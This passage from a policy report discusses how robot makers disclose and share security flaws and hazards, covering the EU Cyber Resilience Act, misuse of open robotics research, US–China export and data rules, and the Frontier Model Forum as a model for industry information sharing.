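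*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* blames such delays partly on a lack of accountability, which leaves customers to deal with the manufacturers' security problems. Its author works in robot security and has a stake in the subject, but his survey of slow repairs also suggests this.

Disclosure gets harder when several companies use the same vulnerable part. If ten labs use the same radio module, all ten need time to prepare a repair, but any of them could leak the vulnerability. If each lab has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. A coordinator can reduce the risk by telling labs only what they need for the repair and setting one publication date for all.

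The EU has made some of this reporting compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products, including robots, to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe security incident. A maker must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and, for an exploited flaw, a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must send these reports to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. These rules apply to Chinese and American companies that sell in the EU, and to products already on the market.

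The maker would not have to report the warehouse robot's flaw until someone exploited it. Rivals do not receive the reports, although the authorities can warn others. From December 2027, makers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and provide security updates. The EU has therefore created a legal duty to tell an outside body quickly about exploited security flaws, but robotics has no such duty for falls.

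### Open research and armed robots

A published design for a capable robot remains useful to anyone who wants to misuse it, unlike a security flaw, which becomes less dangerous once makers repair it. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) cites Ukrainian companies' use of Betaflight, a free flight program, in attack drones and the Islamic State's use of free software with commercial drones. There is also a military version of ROS, the open software that many robotics engineers use. Righetti and Boulanin stress that military use isn't necessarily misuse.

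Their examples mostly concern drones, and they acknowledge that cheap commercial drones mattered more in Ukraine than open software. The risk also depends on what a lab publishes. They consider swarm research easier to misuse than surgical robot research, and finished software easier to misuse than a theoretical paper. By that reasoning, a tested balancing controller deserves more caution than an injury limit, since an army could use the controller to keep an armed robot on its feet. Labs already have commercial reasons to keep their controllers private.

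Righetti and Boulanin propose four kinds of action. Universities would teach robotics students about misuse alongside engineering, and funders and journals would reward researchers for assessing the risks of their work. The field would restrict access to its most dangerous material. For example, users of a risky code library might have to prove who they are and what they want it for, as customers of companies that make synthetic genes often do. Finally, roboticists would agree on unacceptable uses and write them into licences, which would go further than the narrow 2022 pledge against weaponised robots.

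They oppose closing research indiscriminately because they think it would be very damaging. They also recognize that labs or governments could use screening as an excuse for secrecy. A robotics lab could call a report of its robot's falls a security risk when the report is merely embarrassing. An independent reviewer could identify which details would help an attacker and remove only those, leaving a warning about the fall in mid-step almost intact.

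### Sharing between American and Chinese makers

Since Chinese companies make most humanoids, American labs can't learn from most of the robots in use unless information crosses the border. US export controls cover technology as well as goods, and explaining a controlled design to a foreign engineer can count as an export. But the controls generally don't apply to published information, and the government has made exceptions for work on standards. Chinese and American engineers can therefore discuss push tests and injury limits in an ISO committee far more easily than they can exchange control software.

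Raw recordings are harder to share than written accounts. Since April 2025 a US rule has restricted deals that give Chinese companies access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans, which can include facial images and precise locations. China requires a government security assessment before a company exports data classed as important. Either country's rules could restrict sharing a fleet's camera footage, but they probably wouldn't restrict a written account of a robot's fall that identifies no people or site.

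China's rules on security flaws create a sharper conflict. Since 2021 companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid people to give details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese lab found a flaw in an American radio module, it could tell the module's manufacturer but not the American robot makers that use the module, who would have to wait for the manufacturer to warn them. An American lab that reported a flaw to a Chinese maker would have to assume that the Chinese government would learn of it before a repair was ready.

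### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies have an arrangement that robot makers could copy. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse or break into models, and worrying new capabilities. The agreement focuses on serious risks to public safety, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

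The information is a club good, available only to members. This makes companies more willing to describe a flaw they haven't repaired, and a small group can more easily notice who contributes nothing. But outsiders can't check whether members share much or whether anyone acts on what they learn. The forum has announced that members share information, but it has published little about how often they do or which repairs resulted.

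In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share signs that Chinese rivals were copying their models. Copying can be a safety problem because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but stopping it also protects the members' sales. A similar group of robot makers could start by warning each other about attackers and end up keeping out competitors.

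Humanoid makers don't appear to have a comparable agreement. Their engineers meet in standards committees, which write rules for future robots and aren't designed to handle an urgent warning about a current one. The car industry has had a centre for exchanging warnings about cyberattacks since 2015, and the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of such warnings was unlikely to break the law. Robot makers could therefore start by sharing security flaws, then add hazards such as the fall in mid-step. If they modelled membership on the Frontier Model Forum, which has no Chinese members, they would exclude Agibot and Unitree, even if those companies' robots used the same radio module.
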